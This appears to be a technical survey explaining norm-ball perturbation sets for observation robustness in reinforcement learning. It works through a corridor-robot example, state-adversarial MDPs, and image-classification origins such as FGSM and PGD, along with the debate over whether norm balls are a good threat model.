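# Norm-ball perturbation sets for observation robustness in reinforcement learning

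## States, observations and norm balls

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that collect reward. The rule it learns, called a policy, takes an observation as input and returns an action. Observation robustness is the degree to which a policy keeps performing well when that observation is wrong, because a sensor drifts, a camera image picks up noise or an attacker tampers with the data. To study it, researchers have to specify how wrong the observation may be. They usually let it be any point within a fixed distance ε of the true state. The set of all such points is called a norm ball. Much of the research examines how badly a policy can perform when the observation can be anywhere in this ball.

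### A robot in a corridor

The standard model of the task is the Markov decision process (MDP). Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, define it by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, transition probabilities p and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Here p(s′|s, a) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action.

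Suppose a delivery robot drives along a corridor and has to turn left into a charging bay. Its state is its distance in metres from the near end of the corridor. The doorway of the bay runs from 2.5 m to 3.5 m, and a staircase leads down just past it. At each step the robot either drives forward one metre or turns left. Turning in the doorway docks the robot and earns a reward of 10. Turning anywhere else runs it into the wall, and driving past the doorway sends it down the stairs. Either accident earns −10. The episode ends when the robot docks or has an accident, and any other step forward earns 0.

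A good policy for this task is to drive forward while the position is below 2.5 m and turn otherwise. In general, a policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s. This one assigns probability 1 to a single action in each state.

The robot starts at 1 m, drives to 2 m, then to 3 m, then turns, so its rewards are 0, 0 and 10. The discounted return is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. In tasks that never end, a γ below 1 keeps the sum finite as long as the rewards are bounded. Experimental papers often report the undiscounted sum for an episode instead.

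The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from state s onward under policy π. In the corridor it is 10 at 3 m, 9 at 2 m and 8.1 at 1 m. Each of these numbers follows from the next one along, a relation known as the Bellman equation:

$$V_\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V_\pi(s')\bigr]$$

The action-value function $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. At 2 m, driving forward has an action value of 0.9 × 10 = 9 and turning has one of −10, so wrongly choosing to turn there lowers the expected return by 19.

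So far the policy has taken the robot's true position as input, but a real robot has only a sensor reading. Suppose the true state is s = 2 m and the observation is ŝ = 2.6 m. Because 2.6 is above the policy's threshold of 2.5, the robot turns into the wall. The outcome depends on the true position, so the same turn would have earned 10 if the robot had really been at 2.6 m. Instead, the return from the start falls from 8.1 to −9. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates and hits a wall because the coordinates are inaccurate.

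An error of 0.3 m at the same spot does no harm, since 2.3 is still below 2.5 and the robot drives on. In their survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) state the general rule that a perturbed observation affects the rest of a run only if it changes the policy's decision at that step. On a run through 1, 2 and 3 m, every error smaller than half a metre is harmless. If the robot starts at 1.4 m instead, it passes through 2.4 m, where an error of 0.1 m is enough to cause a crash. The damage an error does therefore depends on its size, on how close the true state is to a point where the policy switches actions, and on how harmful the wrong action is there.

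In the corridor, a single mistake ends the episode. In longer tasks, a wrong action takes the robot, through the environment's normal dynamics, to a state it would otherwise have avoided, and further wrong readings then add to the harm. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this compounding as a main difference from supervised learning, where a model labels each input separately. The paper also warns that overly aggressive attacks during training can make the task unsolvable, so that the agent learns nothing.

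### Wrong readings, wrong actions and changed surroundings

The same robot can crash even with a perfect sensor. Suppose it is at 2 m, the sensor reads 2 m, and the policy correctly selects the forward action. If a fault in the drive makes the robot turn instead, it hits the wall because the action went wrong. If the drive works but the floor is freshly waxed, a command to advance 1 m carries the robot 1.6 m, to 3.6 m, and over the edge of the stairs. In this second case, the fault is in the environment's dynamics, the rule by which one state leads to the next.

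*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty tasks, uses separate modules to model faults in observations, actions and dynamics. Sensor noise and time delays distort observations, inaccurate execution or malfunction alters actions, and the gap between simulator and reality or changes in wind and friction alter dynamics. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark of simulated piano playing, keeps the same separation. Its observation module perturbs the observed positions of the hands and the piano, while its environment module changes gravity, the friction between fingertip and key, and the starting pose of each hand.

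The mathematics also differs from case to case. For actions, *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes two models by Tessler and colleagues. In one, a corrupted action has a fixed probability of replacing the chosen one. In the other, the environment executes a blend of the two actions. For dynamics, papers often add a term ω to the transition rule to represent uncertain physical quantities such as mass or friction, as *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) does in its overview of the field. Zhang and colleagues contrast their problem with the robust MDP, in which the agent sees the true state and the environment picks the transition probabilities that are worst for the agent from a given set.

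A wrong observation does harm only by changing the action the policy chooses. If the policy returns the same action for every reading the sensor could give, the error has no effect. Work on observation robustness therefore concentrates on how a policy's output varies with its input. The waxed floor is different because a change at one step alters the next state, and with it the rest of the run, whatever the policy does. Rewards can also be corrupted, and both benchmarks allow for it, but Schott and colleagues leave them out, reasoning that an agent uses its reward function only in training.

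Researchers studying observation robustness assume that the drive and the floor behave as expected and only the sensor reading is wrong. Zhang and colleagues model this by adding an adversary to the MDP, and they call the result a state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP). The adversary is a rule, written ν, that picks the observation from a perturbation set B(s), the set of all observations allowed when the true state is s.

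### Three ways to measure an error

In the corridor an error is a single number. On an open floor the robot reads two coordinates, and measuring the size of an error requires a rule for combining them. Write the error as δ = ŝ − s, with coordinates δ₁ to δₙ. Three rules, called norms, are in common use:

- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|. It is the distance a taxi covers on a rectangular street grid.
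- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), the ordinary straight-line distance.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest of the absolute values, max |δᵢ|.

All three are ℓp norms. For finite p, ‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and the ℓ∞ norm is the limit as p grows. The ℓp ball of radius ε around s is the set of all points ŝ with ‖ŝ − s‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The choice of norm decides which errors count as possible. Take a radius of 0.1 m and three errors in the robot's reading:

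| Error in (x, y) | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size | Lies inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.141 | 0.1 | the ℓ∞ ball only |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | all three, on the boundary of each |
| (0.05, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.05 | all three, on the boundary of the ℓ1 ball |

On the floor, the ℓ1 ball is a diamond, the ℓ2 ball is a disc around it, and the ℓ∞ ball is a square around both. Their areas are 0.02, about 0.031 and 0.04 square metres. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2, a large error in x leaves less room for an error in y. Under ℓ∞, each coordinate can be off by up to ε in either direction, and all of them can reach that limit at once.

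The gap between the balls widens as the number of coordinates, n, increases. A corner of the ℓ∞ ball lies at a straight-line distance of ε√n from the centre, which is about 1.4ε for two coordinates and 10ε for a hundred.

Zhang and colleagues use the ℓ∞ ball in their experiments. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) also uses an ℓ∞ ball for continuous states but cuts it off at the limits of the state space, so the adversary cannot present, for instance, a position outside the building.

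### Simulated robots and game screens

Most experiments in this field use one of two test beds with very different inputs. One is MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which policies control jointed figures, and the other is a collection of Atari 2600 video games. Researchers commonly run both through Gymnasium, an open-source library that Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues present in *Gymnasium* (2024) as a standard interface between environments and training algorithms.

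A MuJoCo observation is a list of physical quantities. The Farama Foundation's documentation page *Hopper* describes a one-legged figure that hops forward, whose observation has 11 entries: the height of the torso in metres, four angles in radians, two velocities in metres per second and four angular velocities in radians per second. The policy outputs three torques, one for each joint. The reward at each step is 1 point for staying upright plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. The episode ends when the torso drops to 0.7 m or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), and otherwise after 1,000 steps, or eight seconds of simulated time. Observations for other figures can be far longer, such as the 348 entries in the current version of the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*.

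The hopper's observation omits its horizontal position by default, so even an error-free observation is not the complete state of the simulation. A ball described as "around the true state" is therefore actually centred on the error-free observation. The distinction seldom matters for the hopper, since its horizontal position has little effect on how it should hop.

It matters more in Atari, where the policy takes images as input. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), a guide to reproducing a widely used training algorithm, describes the usual preprocessing. The program converts each 210 × 160 colour frame to an 84 × 84 grey image, then stacks the last four because a single image does not show which way an object is moving. The policy thus receives 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, so a norm ball around this input has 28,224 dimensions.

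Before the numbers reach the policy, the program usually normalises them, which means putting them on a common scale. For images, it divides every pixel's grey level, which runs from 0 to 255, by a fixed 255. The results lie between 0 and 1, and a change of one grey level becomes 1/255, or about 0.004. In their Atari experiments, Zhang and colleagues let the adversary change each pixel by at most one grey level. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library of robust training algorithms, allows eight levels, or 8/255, in a car-racing game.

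Physical quantities have no such natural range, and a tenth of a metre is not comparable with a tenth of a radian per second. The usual method therefore rescales each coordinate using its past values. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.vector.stateful_observation* keeps a running mean and variance for each coordinate, subtracts the mean, and divides by the standard deviation, the typical distance from the mean. In the corridor, error-free runs through 1, 2 and 3 m have a mean of 2 m and a standard deviation of about 0.82 m, so a reading of 2.6 m becomes 0.6 / 0.82, or about 0.73. Both Zhang and colleagues and *RobustRLlib* apply their radii to MuJoCo observations after this step, so ε is measured in standard deviations rather than metres or radians.

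### What the ball assumes about errors

Zhang and colleagues define the SA-MDP without requiring B(s) to take a particular form. They describe it as usually a task-specific set of states neighbouring s, give bounded sensor error as an example, and suggest that the adversary can represent worst-case measurement noise. They choose a norm ball for B(s) only in the experiments. This leaves the question of when "every observation within ε of the truth" is a good description of the errors that can occur.

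How well a norm ball models a given sensor's errors depends on whether the real errors stay inside the ball and whether the sensor could really return the other points in it. The corridor robot can fail either condition. If its position reading arrives one step late, the error is a full metre while the robot drives and zero once it has stood still for a step, and no single radius describes both cases well. If a two-coordinate sensor is mounted 5 cm too far to the left, every reading is wrong by the same 5 cm in the same direction. A ball wide enough to include that error also includes countless others that the sensor never makes, and a policy trained against the whole ball guards against all of them.

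*Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) replaces the single ε with a separate radius for each coordinate, and these radii may vary by state. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* keeps the ball and explicitly excludes semantic changes outside it, meaning changes to what an observation shows about the scene, such as a pedestrian missing from a camera image.

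## Why image-classification research settled on the norm ball

The norm ball came to reinforcement learning from image classification, the task of giving a picture a label such as "dog" or "7". Researchers there adopted it between 2013 and 2017 and have offered five reasons for it. Changes inside a small ball should be invisible to people, and they should leave the correct label unchanged. An algorithm can move any point back into the ball with little computation. Researchers can prove statements about every point in the ball and compare results between papers that use the same one. Some of these reasons have held up much better than others, and some are weaker when the input is a list of joint angles instead of a picture.

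### The nearest misclassified image

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, began with an assumption about how a classifier behaves near an image it already labels correctly. A tiny change does not normally turn a picture of a dog into a picture of something else, so a good network should keep its answer throughout a small neighbourhood of the image. To test this, they looked for the smallest change r that makes a classifier f give the image x a chosen wrong label l:

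$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here m is the number of pixels, and the last condition keeps every pixel between black (0) and white (1). Because the exact problem is hard to solve, they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss for the label l, which falls as the network assigns l a higher probability. They then adjusted the weight to find the smallest change that still produced the wrong label.

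The search succeeded on every image they tried, and the altered images, which they called adversarial examples, looked almost the same as the originals. Some of their tests used MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. An average change of 0.058 per pixel (the root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) was enough to make one small network misread every training image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused that network no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images. An optimiser can easily find harmful points that are so rare that random sampling almost never hits them.

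This work used the norm to measure the distance to the nearest error, not to define a ball of fixed radius. It presented the result as a finding about neural networks and did not involve an attacker.

### The fast gradient sign method

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) fixed the radius in advance and switched to the ℓ∞ norm. The paper argued that a classifier has no good reason to change its answer if every pixel changes by less than the sensor or file format can record. An 8-bit image, for example, records each pixel in steps of 1/255 of the full range and discards anything finer. Because this condition applies to each pixel separately, it describes an ℓ∞ ball.

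They then used a linear model to explain why such small changes can matter. A linear model multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results to get a score, $w^\top x$. A perturbation η changes the score by

$$w^\top\eta=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\eta_i$$

Each η_i may lie anywhere between −ε and ε. The largest possible value of $w_i\eta_i$ is ε|w_i|, which η_i reaches by taking the full size ε and the same sign as w_i. Because the ℓ∞ ball lets every coordinate reach its limit at once, the worst perturbation does this everywhere:

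$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w),\qquad w^\top\eta=\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|=\varepsilon m n$$

In this formula, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. An Atari observation has 28,224 inputs. If every weight has size 0.1 and each pixel changes by one grey level (ε = 1/255), the score can move by 28,224 × 0.1 / 255, or about 11. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the effects cancel and the typical shift is 0.1 × √28,224 / 255, or about 0.07. The worst case is 168 times as large, although each pixel changes by the same amount in both cases.

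A neural network is not linear, but close to a given input its loss J is approximately linear, and the gradient ∇ₓJ takes the place of the weights. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each input increases. Stepping by ε in the direction of its signs gives the fast gradient sign method:

$$\tilde{x}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\bigr)$$

Here θ denotes the network's parameters and y the correct label. The method needs only one gradient, while the earlier search needed many. The step gives the exact worst point in the ball for a logistic regression model that classifies handwritten digits as 3s or 7s, and it raised that model's error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. The first attacks on reinforcement-learning policies reused this step.

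Because the step takes so little computation, Goodfellow and colleagues could also generate new attacks throughout training. A network trained on equal parts ordinary and attacked digits misclassified 17.9% of attacked images, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network without this training. Training with random noise of the same maximum size barely helped, leaving the error rate between 86% and 90%.

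The argument about precision no longer justified the radius used in these experiments. A change of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels, which any 8-bit camera records and anyone can see. In a footnote, the paper instead justifies the radius on the grounds that MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered digits. The ball was now justified because changes within it leave the label the same.

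### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single formula:

$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta),\qquad \rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Bigr]$$

In this objective, L(θ, x + δ, y) is the loss of a network with parameters θ when its input is the image x plus a perturbation δ and the correct label is y. S is the set of allowed perturbations, and the maximum is the highest loss that any of them causes for this network and image. The expectation averages that worst loss over images and labels drawn from the data distribution D, and the outer minimum is the smallest average that any choice of θ can achieve. Attacking a network means solving the inner maximization, and adversarial training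 means solving the outer minimization. If the resulting loss is close to zero, no perturbation in S can fool the network on typical images.

The same y appears whatever δ is. The formula thus takes for granted that nothing in S changes the correct answer.

For the inner problem, Mądry and colleagues repeated the sign step in small increments, a method called projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\bigl(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\bigr)$$

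The search starts at a random point in the ball. Each step moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss. If the result is outside the ball, the projection Π moves it to the nearest point in the ball. For an ℓ∞ ball, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. For example, if a pixel is 0.50 in the original image, ε is 0.03 and a step takes the pixel to 0.54, the projection sets it to 0.53.

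Such a search is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, because the loss can have many separate peaks, but there is experimental evidence that it does well. For each of several images, the team started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball. The runs ended at many different places, but with very similar losses. The team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Training against the single sign step was inadequate at larger radii, because networks adapted to the narrow range of images it produces and had no resistance to PGD.

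Their results set the pattern for later papers, which also named a dataset, a norm and a radius and reported accuracy under attack. The second dataset, CIFAR-10, consists of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Ordinary training, no attack | Training against PGD, no attack | Training against PGD, strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.2% | 98.8% | 89.3% |
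| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.2% | 87.3% | 45.8% |

On MNIST, accuracy fell sharply once the attack's radius went a little beyond the 0.3 used in training.

### Changes that people cannot see

Mądry and colleagues wrote that S, the set of allowed perturbations, should capture how similar two images look, and they left better measures of similarity to future research. Using a norm ball for S assumes that attackers need their changes to be invisible and that a norm measures visibility.

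In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined the security justification. They counted well over fifty papers that defended classifiers against norm-bounded changes, mostly citing security as the reason, but found no convincing example of a real product or service whose attacker would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers are cooperating. A spammer composes an image from scratch and has no original to stay close to. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which always works and requires no knowledge of machine learning. They acknowledged that subtle changes can help an attacker escape notice for longer, but an attacker whose subtle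 change fails can still try an obvious one.

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), an overview of the field by one of the inventors of the sign step, also describes the norm ball as a tool for basic research, in its commentary on a slide titled "Real Attacks Will not be in the Norm Ball".

The second assumption also fails. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable but usually produces a large change in any ℓp norm. If the left half of an 84 × 84 image is black and the right half is white, shifting it one pixel to the right turns a column of 84 pixels from white to black. That change measures 1 in ℓ∞ and about 9.2 (√84) in ℓ2. Changing every pixel in the image by one grey level measures only 0.004 in ℓ∞ and 0.33 in ℓ2.

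Making the norm ball larger does not solve the problem. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows a photograph of a tennis ball next to two altered copies. One copy looks the same as the original although it differs by 24.3 in ℓ2, while the other differs by only 23.2 but no longer contains the tennis ball. Any ℓ2 ball around the photograph that contains the invisible change therefore also contains the one that removes the object.

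A small enough ball contains only invisible changes, as Gilmer and colleagues accept, but it leaves out most other invisible changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, sums up the current view by calling the ball "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". The argument from visibility is meaningless for the simulated hopper, because its observation is a list of numbers that nobody looks at. The argument could apply to policies that take camera images as input, but shifts and similar natural changes can also harm those policies.

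### A label that stays the same

Goodfellow gives a different purpose for the norm ball, and calls it a common misconception that changes must be imperceptible. Ideally, researchers would test a classifier on every possible image, but people would have to label them all. If every image within ε of a labelled one shares its label, researchers can test the classifier on those images without anyone labelling them. On this account, ε should be as large as possible without changing the true class, even if the changes are visible.

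The same overview uses this purpose to choose between norms. Goodfellow added random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to an MNIST digit, which left it readable, and compared the size of that change with the distances between different digits, leaving out 1s because many look like 7s. In ℓ2 the noise measured 4.8, while one 4 and one 9 were only 2.83 apart, so an ℓ2 ball large enough for the noise could also contain a different digit. In ℓ∞ the noise measured 0.3, and the closest pair of different digits were 0.76 apart. The ℓ∞ limit prevents an adversary from erasing or drawing a stroke by concentrating the whole change on a few pixels. Goodfellow recommends ℓ∞ mainly for recognising objects in images.

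Jacobsen and colleagues tested whether the label stays the same. For each digit, they found a training image of a different digit and rotated, shifted and resized it to match the original as closely as possible. They then moved the original towards this match without leaving the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3. Forty people looked at the results, and for 21 of 100 images their most common answer was a different digit from the original. A second version of the attack limited the number of altered pixels (ℓ0) instead, and changed what people saw in 55 of 100 cases.

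A classifier that gives the same answer throughout the ball must get these images wrong. The paper calls this fault excessive invariance, meaning that the classifier's answer stays the same although the object has changed. In the extreme case, a classifier that answers "7" for every image is useless, even though no perturbation can change its output.

The paper also argues that training for robustness makes this fault worse, but the evidence is mixed. The undefended network was already wrong on all 21 images altered within the ℓ∞ ball, so robust training could not do worse on them. On the ℓ0 images, the undefended network agreed with people 54% of the time. Among the defended networks for which these images were a fair test, two agreed less often, at 47% and 38%, and one slightly more often, at 58%. The evidence that labels change inside a standard ball is much stronger, and it is enough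 to show that a radius can be too large as well as too small.

### Projection and proof

Norm balls are easy to project onto. Projection onto an ℓ∞ ball clips each coordinate, and projection onto an ℓ2 ball shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε. No comparable formula exists for "all images that a person would call a tennis ball". But clipping works equally well when each coordinate has its own limits, so easy projection is a reason to use boxes in general and doesn't justify using the same ε for every coordinate.

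Projecting onto the ball takes little compute, but finding the exact worst point in it is NP-hard for neural networks, which means no known method solves every case in reasonable time. An attack may therefore fail only because its search was poor. Gilmer and colleagues cite three papers that together showed 18 proposed defences to be weaker than first reported.

A proof avoids this difficulty. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) explains that an attack gives a lower bound on how much the output can change in the worst case, while a certificate proves an upper bound. The gap between the two bounds is often large.

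Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, give the fullest defence of this work. They acknowledge the complaint that the ball is both too weak, because real attackers do not stay inside it, and too strong, because few attackers control every pixel. They answer that a proof needs a precisely defined set, and that similarity of meaning cannot be defined precisely. A second network could judge whether two images mean the same thing, but an adversary could fool that network too, which would make the proof worthless. They also argue that methods developed for the ball carry over to other sets. For example, researchers can bound the angle by which an image is rotated, which is a single number, even though the rotated images do not form a ball in pixel space.

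They also prove a lower bound on a classifier's accuracy across a whole dataset when an adversary can choose any perturbations of size ε. The accuracy is at least the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and for which it also has a certificate. The theorem requires that inputs with different correct labels lie at least 2ε apart and that the correct label not change within ε of any input.

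The corridor robot should drive forward at 2 m and turn at 3 m. These positions are 1 m apart, so ε can be at most 0.5 m. With ε = 0.6 m, a reading of 2.5 m could come from either position, and no policy can respond correctly to both. On MNIST, the digits that people relabeled in the experiment by Jacobsen and colleagues violate the second condition at the usual radius of 0.3.

Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that, for a network not trained for certification, the best methods they cite could take five minutes per image and still leave at least a fifth of the images undecided. They therefore recommend building certification into training. Goodfellow's 2018 objection still applies, however, because each certificate covers only changes within one particular ball.

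### A common yardstick

Most obviously, the norm ball succeeded by making results comparable. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain that a claim of robustness is testable only if it specifies which attacks it covers. If researchers claim that a defence withstands ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, a single successful attack of size 1.4 refutes the claim, but one of size 3 does not.

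Goodfellow had hoped that methods that did well on this simple test would also do well beyond it. Instead, the methods that scored best optimised the test score directly, and their gains did not carry over. Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated this on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained, which other researchers had repeatedly failed to break inside its norm ball. When they changed only background pixels, with no limit on the size of the change, the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a straight line across the digit at a random angle also caused an error, typically after six attempts. Mangal and colleagues cite two studies in which ℓp robustness did improve robustness to other changes, so it sometimes transfers, but not reliably.

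Training that improves scores inside the ball can also increase errors on unaltered photographs. In the CIFAR-10 results above, training against PGD raised the error rate on these photographs from 4.8% to 12.7%. An attacker who submits ordinary photographs until one is misclassified would therefore do better against the defended network. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and conclude that a defence which increases ordinary errors should count as making a system less secure. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees in the same paper. He argues that security depends on whether an attacker can easily find an error and repeat it, and that the right balance between robustness and ordinary accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. One robust classifier of ImageNet photographs was the better choice only if at least about 7% of its inputs came from an attacker of the assumed kind.

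Gilmer and colleagues think the research should continue as a contribution to machine learning itself, because small perturbations reveal how networks generalise, the ball gives a way to test them on unlabelled points, and errors are worth removing regardless of who finds them. Carlini and colleagues add a reason that matters more for robots and their sensors. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a deliberate search for the worst case may find it immediately. If a strong adversary cannot cause a failure, random errors are unlikely to cause one either. For sensors, this reasoning holds only if the errors that occur by chance lie inside the set the adversary searched.

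### The debate in 2025 and 2026

In *Position*, a paper on attacks against language models, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the norm ball as a "necessary" but "not sufficient" condition for robustness. They say it made methods comparable, and that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved. Schwinn and colleagues call such constraints "tractable but incomplete". Both groups regret that work on language models has no equally clear standard, so the ball's reputation as a way to compare methods has, if anything, improved.

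Whether robustness inside the ball is necessary depends on the radius. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2019 that a model which fails inside the ball would almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. That is plausible if the ball allows changes of only a few grey levels, but wrong if it is large enough to include images with a different correct label, because a good classifier should change its answer for those images.

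Recent work also casts doubt on whether the norm ball is a good foundation for broader robustness. *TaFD* (2026) reports that training a classifier to resist fine ℓp changes conflicts with training it to resist large changes that preserve meaning, such as rotations. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) replaces the norm with a threat function d(x, δ), which rates how serious a change δ is for a particular image x. The allowed set contains every change rated at most ε, and the ordinary ball is the special case d(x, δ) = ‖δ‖ₚ. A well-chosen function could give a one-pixel shift a low rating and the removal of a tennis ball a high one, but someone still has to choose the function.

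The convention persists, including in robotics. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) tests models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It uses PGD in an ℓ∞ ball, which it calls "the field-standard threat model and a conservative safety baseline". The baseline is conservative for errors inside the ball, but a camera misaligned by a single pixel can produce an error outside it.

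## The decision problem when observations can be perturbed

In image classification, an allowed perturbation does not change the image's correct label. A reinforcement-learning policy has no such label and is judged by its return, which depends on a whole sequence of actions, each chosen from an observation that may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues use the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) to work out what a policy can still achieve under these conditions.

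### One step of the SA-MDP

An SA-MDP is a tuple (S, A, B, R, p, γ). It adds the perturbation sets B(s) to an ordinary MDP. Each step runs as follows:

1. The environment is in the true state s.
2. The adversary picks an observation ŝ = ν(s) from B(s).
3. The policy draws an action a from π(·|ŝ).
4. The environment moves to s′ with probability p(s′|s, a) and pays the reward R(s, a, s′).

The observation ŝ is used only in step 3, and the next state follows from s. Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary reacts only to the current state, by a fixed rule, and they leave adversaries with memory to later work.

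B(s) need not be a ball, though Zhang and colleagues note that an unlimited adversary can make the problem trivial, because the observation then carries no information. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, by McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), gives an example in which B(s) varies by state. An agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid with patches of lava, and an attacker can interfere only in two corner regions. Everywhere else, B(s) contains only s. The ordinary optimal route passes through one of these regions, and it earns 3 without an attack and −100 when the attacker falsifies the agent's observed position. A defended policy steers between the two regions and still earns 3 under the strongest attack. If B(s) were the same ball around every state, the agent would have no safe region to steer through.

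Zhang and colleagues define B(s) as a set of states. The ℓ∞ ball in their experiments departs slightly from this definition, because most points in a ball around an Atari frame are images that the game never displays.

### No label, and no safe margin

Robustness methods from image classification need a correct label for each input. For policies that choose from a short list of actions, Zhang and colleagues use the policy's own best action in the true state as that label. This measures how consistently the policy acts, not how well. For example, a corridor robot that turns whatever its sensor reads is perfectly consistent even though it hits the wall on its first step.

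Mistakes can build up over a run even without a faulty neural network, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) show in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. They stored a policy for a small grid as a table of the best action for every cell, so it had no approximation error for an attacker to exploit. The adversary could report any of the four neighbouring cells instead of the true one, which was enough to make the agent hit a trap repeatedly and its total reward fall without limit. They call this an intrinsic weakness of the policy, and distinguish it from the weakness that image researchers had found in neural networks.

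Finally, neighbouring states may need different actions, so they may not be separated by the kind of gap that image researchers assume between differently labelled pictures. The corridor robot should drive at 2.49 m and turn at 2.51 m. However small ε is, some positions lie within ε of the 2.5 m threshold, and a robot that can start anywhere will sometimes stop at one of them. A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper raised this point, asking whether their method would harm ordinary performance in tasks where the policy must change sharply.

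### From an observation back to the true state

The set B(s) lists the observations that one state can produce. The policy faces the reverse question, because it has an observation and needs to know which states could have produced it:

$$B^{-1}(\hat s)=\{\,s\in S:\hat s\in B(s)\,\}$$

For a norm ball of fixed radius, this reverse set is the ball of the same radius around ŝ, because the distance from s to ŝ equals the distance from ŝ to s. In the corridor with ε = 0.6 m, a reading of 2.5 m means the true position could be anywhere from 1.9 m to 3.1 m.

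Errors of the same size can leave different amounts of doubt about the true state. If a badly mounted sensor shifts every reading by the same 5 cm, each reading has exactly one possible source, so the policy can correct for the error and perform as well as it would with exact readings. If the error can instead be anything within a ball of radius 5 cm, the true position could be anywhere in a 10 cm stretch of corridor. The policy's performance is limited by how many states share a reading and whether those states need different actions.

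Past observations and actions can narrow down which state the agent is in. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, track every state compatible with the history. After each step, the new list contains the states that the last action could have reached from a state on the old list and whose perturbation sets contain the new observation. A robot that knows it started at 1 m and has driven forward 1 m must be at 2 m, whatever its sensor reads. If it could have started at either 1 m or 2 m, the adversary can report 1.5 m and then 2.5 m in both cases, so the history does not show where it started.

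### The worst adversary for a fixed policy

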